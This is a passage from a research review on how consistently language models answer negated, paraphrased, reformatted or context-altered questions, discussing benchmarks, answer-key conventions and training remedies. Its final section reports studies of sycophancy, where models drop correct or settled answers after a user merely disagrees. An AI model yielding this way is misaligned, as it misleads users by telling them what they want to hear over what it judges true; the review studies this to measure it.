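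In *LogiConBench*, Chen et al. (2026) generated lists of linked statements and worked out every consistent way to label them. On the hardest of their three tasks, the best of 14 models gave an exactly correct answer only 34% of the time.

### Reasoning effort and the meaning of "all"

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%, largely because the model made fewer mistakes on contrapositives. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%, failing 47 families in each setting, but its consistency on nested negation rose from 50% to 94% with high effort, while on quantifier questions it fell from 92% to 20%. Excluding the quantifier families, its overall consistency rose from 85.7% to 97.7%. Telling the models to think step by step added only 1.4 points for GPT-5.4-mini and nothing for GPT-5.4.

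At high effort, GPT-5.4 got 119 of the 250 quantifier questions wrong, answering "Cannot be determined" to all 119. Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution. The model and the answer key may instead follow different conventions about the word "all".

Suppose a question states that all unicorns are hairy and asks whether some unicorns are hairy. In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, the answer is yes, because "all unicorns" presupposes that unicorns exist. In modern logic, the statement means only that if anything is a unicorn, it is hairy. This is true even if there are no unicorns, so the right answer is "Cannot be determined".

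Strong reasoning models tend to follow the modern convention. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 24 forms of syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. All 24 are valid in traditional logic, but only 15 are valid in modern logic. GPT-5 judged exactly those 15 valid every time, scoring 100% by the modern standard and 62.5% by the traditional one. In English, GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning mode, scored about 68% by the modern standard and 94% by the traditional one. Reasoning mode raised the modern score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 70% to 98% on English syllogisms about things that exist.

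Not every model applies one convention consistently. In English, Gemini 3 Pro rejected nearly all the disputed inferences about things that exist and accepted nearly all of those about things that don't. This is backwards, because the inference from "all" to "some" can fail only when the things don't exist.

A model that follows the modern convention can lose marks on a test that assumes the traditional one. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a syllogism competition. The competition assumed the traditional convention, but the entry used a standard logic program that follows the modern one, so the team had to add the "some" statements itself.

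Gu and Chen don't print any of their quantifier questions, so readers can't tell from the paper how many depend on this dispute. They do report that the model treated valid inferences about "all" and "some" as undetermined, which would fit a switch to the modern convention. But a model that had only switched conventions should treat equivalent questions alike, and GPT-5.4 did not. Across the 50 quantifier families, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 base questions, 38 double negations and only five contrapositives. In at least 33 families, it therefore called the double negation undetermined but gave a definite answer to the contrapositive. Unless those rewrites stop being equivalent under the modern convention, the model was inconsistent under both conventions.

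The results for o4-mini also suggest that the dispute isn't the full explanation. It failed only 11 families in the whole test, so it gave all the expected answers in at least 39 of the 50 quantifier families. OpenAI introduced it with o3, which followed the modern convention almost perfectly in Zang and colleagues' test. If most of the quantifier questions depended on the convention, o4-mini would probably have failed more of them. The fall to 20% may therefore exaggerate the damage that reasoning did, but marking probably doesn't explain all of it.

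### When "not" asks for agreement

Another problem for negation tests is that negated questions in English can be ambiguous. "Is it not correct that she is coming?" literally means "Is it incorrect that she is coming?", but people usually say it when they expect to hear that she is coming. The wording with "incorrect" has only the literal meaning.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) compared two forms of negation in questions about words like "probably", "might" and "must". With reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, 29 models averaged 52.3% accuracy when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of "Yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. This would happen if the model interpreted the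 question as a request for agreement, as many people would.

Ambiguity is only part of the explanation. "Is it not probable that…?" also invites a yes, but the models got 56.5% of those questions right, compared with 29.2% for "Does it not follow that…?" Many models also tended to give the same answer regardless of the question. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model on the lower of its accuracies on questions where the right answer was "Yes" and questions where it was "No". Only nine of the 29 models beat the 50% expected from guessing.

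That score is probably too harsh, because part of the answer key is doubtful. If Savir might be at a party, it doesn't follow that he will probably be there or that he probably won't. Yet the key marks "Yes" as the correct answer to whether it is false that he will probably be there. Gemma 4 31B, the open Google model with the highest overall accuracy, got nearly every question right when asked whether a conclusion was valid or invalid. On "Does it follow…?" and "Does it not follow…?" together, it scored 50%, as it would if it had answered every plain question correctly and read every "not" question as a request for agreement.

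CRTBench's double negations have the same weakness. Someone who reads "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" as "Surely the ground isn't wet?" will answer "No", which counts as an error. The capital letters encourage the literal reading but don't guarantee it. Some of GPT-5.4-mini's failures on double negation may therefore be misreadings of the question rather than mistakes in logic. Such misreadings can't explain its failures on contrapositives, where the question stays the same.

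### Opposites and everyday negation

Few people ask questions with two or three stacked negations. Gu and Chen generated theirs from templates, and they caution that their results apply to controlled rewrites, not natural variation in language. Such questions can show that a model doesn't apply a logical rule reliably, but not how often a user would notice. The passive and single-negation versions are closer to ordinary speech, and the models' answers to them were compatible with their base answers 92% to 99.7% of the time.

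People often express negation with an opposite word, for example by asking whether a path is dangerous instead of whether it is safe. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions using synonyms, antonyms, and weaker and stronger phrases that seek agreement. They found that many models were especially prone to inconsistent answers when a question used an antonym, and that phrases seeking agreement made "Yes" more likely. Some of these tendencies were present before post-training, which did not fully remove them.

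Antonyms need careful selection because many pairs leave a middle ground. Soup can be neither hot nor cold, so a model that answers "No" to both "Is the soup hot?" and "Is the soup cold?" hasn't contradicted itself.

Even when two questions are exact opposites, incompatible answers can have several causes. Suppose a model answers "No" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it. It may have no settled view, or it may favor the word "No" or the option printed second. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that the usual flipped question can't separate these causes, because the verdict, the word and the position all change together. A preference for the word is plausible, since Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models leaned towards "No" in English, whether or not it meant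 agreement.

According to Hasan and colleagues, Elkins and Chun (2026) studied negated instructions in ethical decisions and found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. But a model that endorsed every action put to it would also score 100%, so these rates are weak evidence of a problem with negation unless the rates for the same instructions without negation are much lower.

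### Newer models

Strong models still lose some accuracy when a problem changes form. *InvariantBench* presents each of 1,200 problems in four equivalent forms and reports a drop of 1% to 5% for strong models and more than 10 points for smaller ones. The best systems were fully consistent on just over 48% of the problems and most models on fewer than 5%, while people were consistent on more than 98%.

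*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, nearly all released since late July 2026, on 136 families of elementary questions. Each family has four similar questions, and to pass it a model must answer each question correctly four times. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right and passed 80.5% to 92.4% of families. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of families, so these models' errors cluster in a few difficult families. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, which makes the test harder than a random sample of simple questions. People each answered one question per family once, and were right 90.8% of the time.

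This is weak evidence about negation, since only five of the 136 families test logical deduction or checking that something did not happen, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual tasks. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested negation more directly by asking models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then their negations. Any other city would be a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", but models often said "Madrid" again. When their first answer was correct, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated it 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%.

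The study also found that the open models were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it, even though someone who is sure that the capital is Madrid should find it easier to rule Madrid out. The questions are strange enough that a model might reasonably treat them as typing errors, but that wouldn't easily explain this finding.

Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause inside four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They compared the model's internal activity with and without the negation, and found that negation shifts this activity in much the same direction whatever the question is about. When they subtracted that shift, the original answer came back in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift weakens the parts of the model that retrieve the original answer, "Madrid", strengthens those that indicate the type of answer (here, a city), and promotes a favored alternative such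 as "Paris".

The model thus makes the original answer less likely without ruling it out, and can still give that answer if its support is strong enough. The method also fails when the model's most likely alternative is the original answer. The researchers then trained models to shift further away from an answer the more confident they were in it. This reduced the repetitions and did less damage to the models' general abilities than standard fine-tuning.

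## Paired questions: paraphrases of the same question

Paraphrasing a question doesn't change its answer, so a model only has to recognize the question, whereas with a negated question it has to work out how the answer changes.

### Fill-in-the-blank facts

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel to test the language models of 2021, which filled in missing words rather than holding conversations. The set covers 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. For each relation, the researchers started with one template, such as "X was born in Y", then took correct paraphrases from an existing collection, found others in Wikipedia sentences and wrote more themselves. This produced 328 templates, between 2 and 20 per relation. Graduate students checked a sample of the paraphrases and accepted 95.5%.

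The researchers then put a real subject into every template, left the object blank and measured how often pairs of answers matched. Such models often fill a blank with a word that isn't a possible answer, so the researchers let them choose only from a list of suitable words, such as place names for a birthplace. This restriction also made the task easier.

BERT-large, the most consistent model, gave matching answers on only 61.1% of paraphrase pairs. It answered that Adriaan Pauw "was born in" Amsterdam, "is native to" Madagascar and is a "Luxembourg-born person". It named Microsoft, Google or Sony as the maker of iCloud, depending on the wording. Its consistency was 92% on questions about capital cities but 44% on questions about who owns something. The large version of each model was more consistent than the small one, but size was not the only influence. BERT, which was trained mainly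 on Wikipedia, was more consistent than RoBERTa and ALBERT, whose training text was more varied. The researchers suggest that other sources may have contradicted some of Wikipedia's facts.

### Four benchmarks in new words

Modern chatbots write their answers freely, so Faghih and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested 13 models on free-form answers. They used random samples from four benchmarks: 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA (which covers common misconceptions), 989 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 152 harder problems from MATH-500.

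GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone". The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the rest asked for the same information, and another model checked that each version implied the other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs that passed and agreed that 92% to 98%, depending on the benchmark, asked exactly the same thing. The tested models answered with deterministic decoding, equivalent to temperature zero.

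Average accuracy over all wordings stayed within 7.3 points of accuracy on the original wording. But the mismatch rate reached 23.3%, and up to 47.6% of paraphrase sets had conflicting labels. On TruthfulQA, Qwen 3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% both on the original questions and by majority vote, although the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions.

These figures come from comparing labels, not the answers themselves. For factual questions, the labels are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". A switch from one wrong answer to another therefore doesn't count as a mismatch, but a switch from a right answer to "I don't know" does, even though it isn't a contradiction. GPT-4o had a mismatch rate of 19.1% on SimpleQA. It declined to answer 55.8% of the original questions and 65.6% by majority vote, so at least half of its mismatches were switches from answering to declining.

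### How a stable average hides changing answers

The invented results below show how accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Majority of paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? | right | right | right | right | right |
| Who designed the library? | right | right | right | right | right |
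| How long is the tunnel? | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Which river feeds the lake? | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
| Who founded the museum? | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Accuracy is 60% in every column, but the mismatch rate is 40% because the majority answer is wrong for the tunnel, which the model first got right, and right for the lake, which it first got wrong.

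GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA show the same effect. Its accuracy was 38.3% on the original questions and 38.4% by majority vote. The majority vote failed to give a correct answer on 11.3% of the questions the model had originally answered correctly (4.3% of all questions), but was correct on 7.2% of the remaining questions (4.4% of all questions). The rest of the 13.9% mismatch rate came from switches between a wrong answer and no answer. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorization of benchmark questions can't fully explain such results, because it would favor the original wording, and rewording often turned wrong answers into right ones.

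Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, measured how much of a model's performance depends on wording. Let θ be the share of a question's wordings that the model gets right. Two wordings picked at random are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Averaged over all questions, this gives:

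consistency = 1 − 2 × average of θ(1 − θ)

In the table, θ is 0.5 for the tunnel and the lake, and 0 or 1 for the other questions. The average of θ(1 − θ) is 0.1, so consistency is 80%. The total variance in correctness is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, of which wording accounts for 0.1, or 42%. A model with 80% accuracy could be 100% consistent if it always got the same questions wrong, or as little as 68% consistent if it got every question right in four out of five wordings.

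Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of everyday reasoning problems. They found that pretraining greatly improved consistency but fine-tuning did not, and no model they tested had both high accuracy and high consistency.

### Right on any wording, right on all

Faghih and colleagues also calculated two limits for each model: the share of questions it answered correctly in at least one wording (80% in the invented table) and the share it answered correctly in all of them (40%). They treat the first as an estimate of the model's knowledge and the second as its reliable knowledge.

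GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording, 85.7% in at least one wording and 58.5% in every wording. On SimpleQA, the figures were 38.3%, 49.2% and 25.0%. BERT-large had a similar spread on ParaRel, with 48.1% correct using the original templates, 65.7% using at least one template and 29.5% using all of them. The gap tended to be widest for models with mid-range accuracy and narrower for stronger ones. Its size on GSM8K is unclear because the paper gives two figures, 70.0% and 87.2%, for the share of questions GPT-4.1 got right in every wording.

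Both limits depend on the number of paraphrases, because each new wording gives the model another chance to be right or wrong at least once. A model might also be right once by luck, though Faghih and colleagues consider this unlikely when the model could have named any of thousands of cities. The argument is weaker for TruthfulQA, where answering many of the questions only requires deciding whether a popular belief is true.

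### Size and reasoning in Qwen 3

Faghih and colleagues studied the effect of model size by testing six Qwen 3 models with reasoning mode off and on. The table gives mismatch rates in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1 / 28.4 | 21.9 / 20.0 | 17.7 / 12.5 | 23.3 / 11.5 |
| 1.7B | 21.8 / 13.7 | 23.1 / 17.7 | 11.4 / 7.2 | 11.9 / 1.6 |
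| 4B | 20.3 / 18.8 | 19.0 / 10.9 | 5.7 / 3.8 | 7.3 / 3.0 |
| 8B | 16.3 / 20.2 | 15.7 / 8.0 | 4.8 / 2.8 | 8.4 / 2.2 |
| 14B | 16.3 / 19.2 | 11.7 / 9.9 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 2.9 |
| 32B | 15.0 / 20.5 | 13.7 / 9.5 | 4.1 / 3.1 | 6.2 / 2.1 |

Larger models were much more stable in mathematics and somewhat more stable on TruthfulQA. Without reasoning, the improvement stopped at 14B on these three benchmarks, and the 32B model did slightly worse. On MATH-500, the difference was one question (nine against eight).

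Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate at every size on the same three benchmarks. The evidence is strongest for GSM8K, where the runs with and without reasoning covered nearly the same number of problems. On TruthfulQA, the 32B model's results cover 275 questions with reasoning and 388 without, so some of the improvement may come from a different mix of questions.

SimpleQA doesn't fit this pattern. Without reasoning, the smallest model looks the most stable, but it got no original questions right and declined 90.3% of them. With reasoning, it attempted about 62% and got almost all of those wrong, and its mismatch rate tripled. Reasoning also made the labels less stable in the models with 8B parameters or more, without making their answers more accurate. Writing out steps can help a model with arithmetic, but it can't supply an obscure fact that the model never learned. All the Qwen models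 got 5% or less of SimpleQA right, so most of their mismatches were switches between a wrong answer and no answer.

### Faulty paraphrases

Some of this instability could come from paraphrases that changed the question. Human agreement was lowest on GSM8K, at 92.4%, so about one paraphrase in 13 was doubtful. One bad paraphrase usually doesn't change a majority vote, but it is enough to make a set of labels conflict or to prevent a perfect score. GSM8K problems had 8.4 paraphrases on average, so if the doubtful ones were distributed at random, about half of the problems would have at least one, although not every doubtful paraphrase would change the answer.

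When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to accept each GSM8K paraphrase, human agreement rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It barely changed for GPT-3.5, at about 12.7%, and rose slightly for the smallest Qwen model. The researchers conclude that their findings hold under stricter filtering. They do for the weaker models, but faulty paraphrases may have caused a third to a half of the original mismatches for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

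A paraphrase can also preserve the facts while hinting at an answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, and found that their answers often shifted towards the stance the wording implied. Faghih and colleagues asked a model to write some paraphrases in a "confident" or "supportive" tone without changing the meaning or sentiment, but a confident tone could still influence the answer.

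### Grading errors and random variation

Grading mistakes can also look like inconsistency, for example if a grader accepts "1/4" for one wording but rejects "0.25" for another. Faghih and colleagues converted equivalent numbers to a single form. For factual answers, they accepted a label only if at least three of four grading models agreed on it. These precautions may not catch every error. Without reasoning, Qwen 3 8B scored 81.1% on the original MATH-500 questions, well below the 4B model's 90.5%. The grading may have missed some correct answers, though the paper doesn't establish the cause.

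Answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and counted an answer as consistent if the model chose it at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were consistent on 53% to 79% of general-knowledge questions, and three much larger models on 96% to 99%. Raising the temperature to 1.0 cut the consistency of Llama-3-8B from 53% to 11%, but that of Llama-3.3-70B only from 98% to 94%. Consistent answers were again not always correct. At the lower temperature, Mixtral 8x7B was consistent on 99% of the questions but consistently wrong on 29%.

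Small models can therefore seem sensitive to wording when they would have changed their answers anyway. Deterministic decoding removes most of this variation, so chance can't easily explain the Maryland results. The large models answered consistently when questions were repeated, which suggests that chance would affect them less even with ordinary sampling. But Pinhanez and colleagues tested only three large models, all on multiple-choice questions.

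### Capital letters and spaces

A model's answer can change even when the wording stays the same. In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025) presented each question in eight formats that differed only in the spacing and capitalization of labels such as "Question:". When asked what machines can do that humans cannot, GPT-4o chose "fly", "answering questions" or "perform work", depending on the format.

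The researchers used deterministic decoding for the models. They also tested three people on 100 true-or-false questions. Two gave almost perfectly consistent answers across the formats. The third was inconsistent on 16.3% of the questions, probably because of lapses of attention, since the rate was 23.8% when the same format was repeated eight times.

Larger models were less sensitive to format, but worked examples and step-by-step prompts did not help. Changing any one of the three formatting features made answers inconsistent about 10% or 11% of the time on average. Which feature mattered most depended on the model, task and prompt, so no single format would avoid the problem.

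Kang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A simple classifier could identify a question's format from this activity with more than 99% accuracy. The more the activity differed between two formats, the more often the answers differed. This correlation was strongest in the middle layers, which suggests that the model doesn't fully separate a question's meaning from its appearance.

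### Newer models

Results on models slightly newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 are mixed. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5. Typos, extra spaces and similar changes to words lowered it more, by 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude more accurate, but only reduced its average loss from changes to words from 2.8 points to 2.4.

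Romanou and colleagues also found that changes to the prompt, including typos and formatting, accounted for more than 25% of the variance in correctness for these two models and around half for most of the open models. Even with a 25% share, a model with 95% accuracy would differ in correctness between two versions of a question only about 2.4% of the time. The researchers ran each prompt once, so the share also includes any random variation between runs.

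In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write difficult paraphrases. They rewarded it when a paraphrase kept the question's meaning, as judged by another model, but led a question-answering model to a wrong answer. Among questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, a single paraphrase led to an error 6% to 10% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and at least one of five paraphrases did so for 15% to 26% of the questions. For the older Qwen2.5-32B, the ranges were 35% to 48% with one paraphrase and 71% to 87% with five.

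These rates overstate the risk from ordinary rewording. On TruthfulQA, the trained paraphraser caused errors in Llama-3.1-8B 55.1% of the time, compared with 34.0% for the same paraphraser before training.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that paraphrasing 262 decision questions caused no statistically reliable change in how often four models made a particular choice. But this average could hide changes in opposite directions, as in the invented table. The newest models with question-by-question results in these studies are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025.

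### Training and prompting for consistency

One remedy is to train a model to give the same answer to every paraphrase. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to produce similar probabilities across ParaRel templates while continuing to train it to fill in the correct words. They used only three relations for training, but consistency on 25 others rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy rose from 45.6% to 47.4%. When they left out the training on correct words, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

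*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that answers yes/no questions about medical images. When the model was trained only for consistency, it learned to give the same answer, such as "Yes", to every question. Adding a penalty for wrong answers prevented this.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their difficult paraphrases. On SimpleQuestions, the source of the training questions, the share answered correctly in all wordings rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The gains also appeared on another benchmark, PopQA, and with paraphrases written by other models. The training seems to have improved consistency more than knowledge. The model still failed on at least one wording of most questions.

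Ordinary fine-tuning can penalize a correct date for being in a different format from the reference answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) avoids this with reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between answers to paraphrases. The paper reports that, on short factual questions, systems that look up documents before answering did better with this method than with fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on several formats did not remove inconsistency between formats.

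Users can ask a model to write several paraphrases of a question before answering it, which requires no retraining. When Faghih and colleagues tested this on part of SimpleQA, the share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, but several of them mainly attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with wrong answers almost unchanged. The test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models' answers became more consistent. Asking a question in several wordings and taking the most common answer wouldn't reliably improve accuracy either, since in the main experiment that answer was usually about as accurate as the answer to the original question.

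## Contradictions within a text and across conversations, languages and settings

Researchers who write paired questions know in advance which answers have to match. Finding contradictions in ordinary text, or across a model's chats with different people, requires first identifying two assertions about the same matter and then deciding whether they conflict. For example, "she grew up in Lyon" is compatible with "she grew up in France" but not with "she has never lived outside Paris".

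A model may also have good reason to answer differently in different contexts. It should give a different dose for a child than for an adult, and it should change a forecast when the news changes. It has contradicted itself only if the two answers conflict and nothing in the context could justify the change.

### Two sentences for the same place in a text

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, avoided the search by producing the pairs themselves. They had four models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects, three times each. For every sentence, a small program extracted the fact in three parts, such as "he / was born / August 15, 1955". The researchers then gave the model the preceding text and the first two parts of the fact, and asked it to write the sentence again. The two parts kept the new sentence on the same subject but left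 the model free to complete the fact differently. ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman, who was born in 1957, was born on August 15, 1955, and the second time that he was born in 1960.

A second model read both sentences and the text before them, explained whether the two sentences conflicted, and then answered yes or no. To check its answers, two people labeled each pair independently and then resolved their disagreements. With ChatGPT as the judge, 73% to 84% of the contradictions it reported were real, and it found 80% to 89% of all the real ones.

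The share of sentences in which the models contradicted themselves ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The stronger models had lower rates but wrote more. GPT-4's descriptions averaged 12.5 sentences and Vicuna's 7.3, so GPT-4 had about 2.0 contradicted sentences per description and Vicuna 1.7.

These are real contradictions, because the preceding text was the same both times. But an ordinary reader would see only one of the two sentences, so the rates don't measure how often a finished text contradicts itself. They are closer to how often two people asking for the same description would get conflicting facts. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were wrong, which suggests it was often guessing.

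On short factual questions, retrieving documents lowered the share of ChatGPT's answers in which the judge reported contradictions from 18.2% to 12.7%. Mündler and colleagues found that the remaining contradictions often arose when the retrieved text was irrelevant or lacked the answer. They also had a model edit conflicting details out of the descriptions, which removed 76% to 90% of the contradictions. This method can't catch an error that the model makes both times.

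Mündler and colleagues left conflicts between different parts of one text to later work. *Lost in Stories* (2026) studies these conflicts with ConStory-Bench, a test of long stories written by models. It sorts inconsistencies into five categories and 19 subtypes and examines where in the story they occur. Judging fiction has its own difficulty, since a character who says two incompatible things may be lying.

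### An irrelevant sentence before the question

Another approach is to keep the question and change what comes before it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a sentence in front of each question that was on the same general topic but had no bearing on the answer. For example, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" came before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They collected 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with varying sentences in front, and measured how far the two sets of answers differed:

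C3 = 1 − distance between the two distributions of answers

C3 stands for cross-contextual consistency, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. The study tested whether answers with a high C3 are more likely to be true. The table below gives the average chance across 16 models, in percent, that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores would give 50%.

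| Test | C3 | Repeated sampling | Paraphrasing | Self-reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 92 | 86 | 84 | 53 |
| Long factual texts (FActScore) | 87 | 86 | 83 | 50 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 85 | 81 | 78 | 53 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 82 | 79 | 77 | 49 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 72 | 64 | 63 | 54 |
| High school statistics (MMLU) | 60 | 58 | 55 | 50 |

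C3 did best on all six tests, although its lead over repeated sampling was sometimes small. The models' stated confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy. On SimpleQA, the two differed by an average of 78 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model asked the same thing repeatedly can get stuck on one wrong answer, and that an extra sentence makes it change that answer if it doesn't know the fact.

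The researchers also divided the questions by average accuracy and average C3, and found a cluster of statistics questions that models answered incorrectly but consistently. This would help explain why C3 predicted so little on statistics questions. C3 as defined could also give a high score to a model that guesses at random both with and without the extra sentence, because the two distributions would be similar.

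The added sentences give no reason to change an answer, so a model that names a different EP when one is added has contradicted itself. But C3 measures susceptibility to context as a shift between distributions and doesn't count such contradictions. Even the strongest models were not fully stable by this measure.

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) added a sentence resembling an answer before each question. Before "Which country is Tokyo in?", for example, they added either a true statement about another city ("Paris is part of France") or a false one about the same city ("Tokyo is part of France"). Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, averaged 80% accuracy with no added sentence, 76% after a true one and 63% after a false one. The base models they were built from averaged 68% with no added sentence,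 36% after a true one and 30% after a false one. Base models may copy the pattern of a sentence in the prompt.

A model that changes its answer about which country Tokyo is in after reading a true remark about Paris has contradicted itself, because the remark has no bearing on where Tokyo is. The case is less clear if the model changes its answer after reading the false statement "Tokyo is part of France". It might treat the statement as an assumption made for the sake of the question, and following it would then show susceptibility to the prompt rather than a conflict in what the model asserts.

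One model, the instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B, also did worse when the added sentence was the answer it had given without context, falling from 81% to 53%. The scoring looked for the expected words in each response, so it would have counted a reply such as "Yes, that's right" as wrong, though the paper doesn't say whether this happened.

Liu and Chu repeated the experiment with 130 opinion questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. The added sentence took a stance on a different question. For example, a statement against having immigrants as neighbors preceded a question about the importance of family. When a model's original answer leaned towards support, 73% to 82% of its new answers stayed on that side, depending on the stance in the added sentence. When the original answer leaned the other way, only 55% to 64% did, compared with 50% expected by chance. Liu and Chu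 assigned each answer to whichever of two prepared statements it resembled more, so a slight change in wording could move a balanced answer to the other side. The results are therefore better evidence that context changes the opinions models express than that models hold contradictory opinions.

Part of the effect comes from a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off 2% to 4% of all heads roughly halved the models' tendency to repeat the added sentence. Average accuracy with a true sentence added to the prompt rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, while accuracy with no added sentence fell by 2.3 points.

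### When the user objects

A user's objection may contain a good reason to change an answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model abandons a correct answer although the user has provided no new information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. A simple flip rate, the share of answers that change after an objection, counts both kinds of change without separating them.

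Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often 11 commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google changed their answers after a user's reply. Each test replayed a question, the model's answer and one line from the user, then asked the model to answer again. A control test left out the user's line. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, the researchers subtracted the rate of changed answers in the control from the rate with the user's line. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time without any objection from the user.

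One set of questions asked whether the narrator's action in each of 240 short stories was wrong or acceptable. The table shows how many percentage points two kinds of objection added to four models' flip rates. In one, the user states the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and in the other, the user mildly questions the answer without giving an opinion.

| Model | Opposite opinion | Mild challenge |
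|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the ranking under opposing opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking under challenges (average correlation −0.01). A test that uses only one kind of objection could therefore rank two models in the opposite order from a test that uses the other kind.

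The effect also depended on how consistently the model had answered before it saw the opposing opinion. Huang and Zhang had asked each model about every story 21 times beforehand. The opposing opinion added about 40 points more on stories where at least four of the 21 answers differed from the rest than on stories where all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, it added 91.7 points on ten borderline stories and 17.5 points on the unanimous ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model may have a lower flip rate only because it started from a firmer answer, not because it is more resistant to suggestion.

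Another person's view can reasonably change a close moral judgment, so reversals on the borderline stories show only that the model can be swayed. Reversals on the unanimous stories are harder to justify. In one of these stories, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times, then called it wrong after the user disagreed without giving a reason.

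Arithmetic makes the distinction clearer, because the right answer doesn't depend on opinion. Huang and Zhang asked six of the models to track two counters over a series of rounds and say whether one of them ended above a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem after an objection. It wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer.

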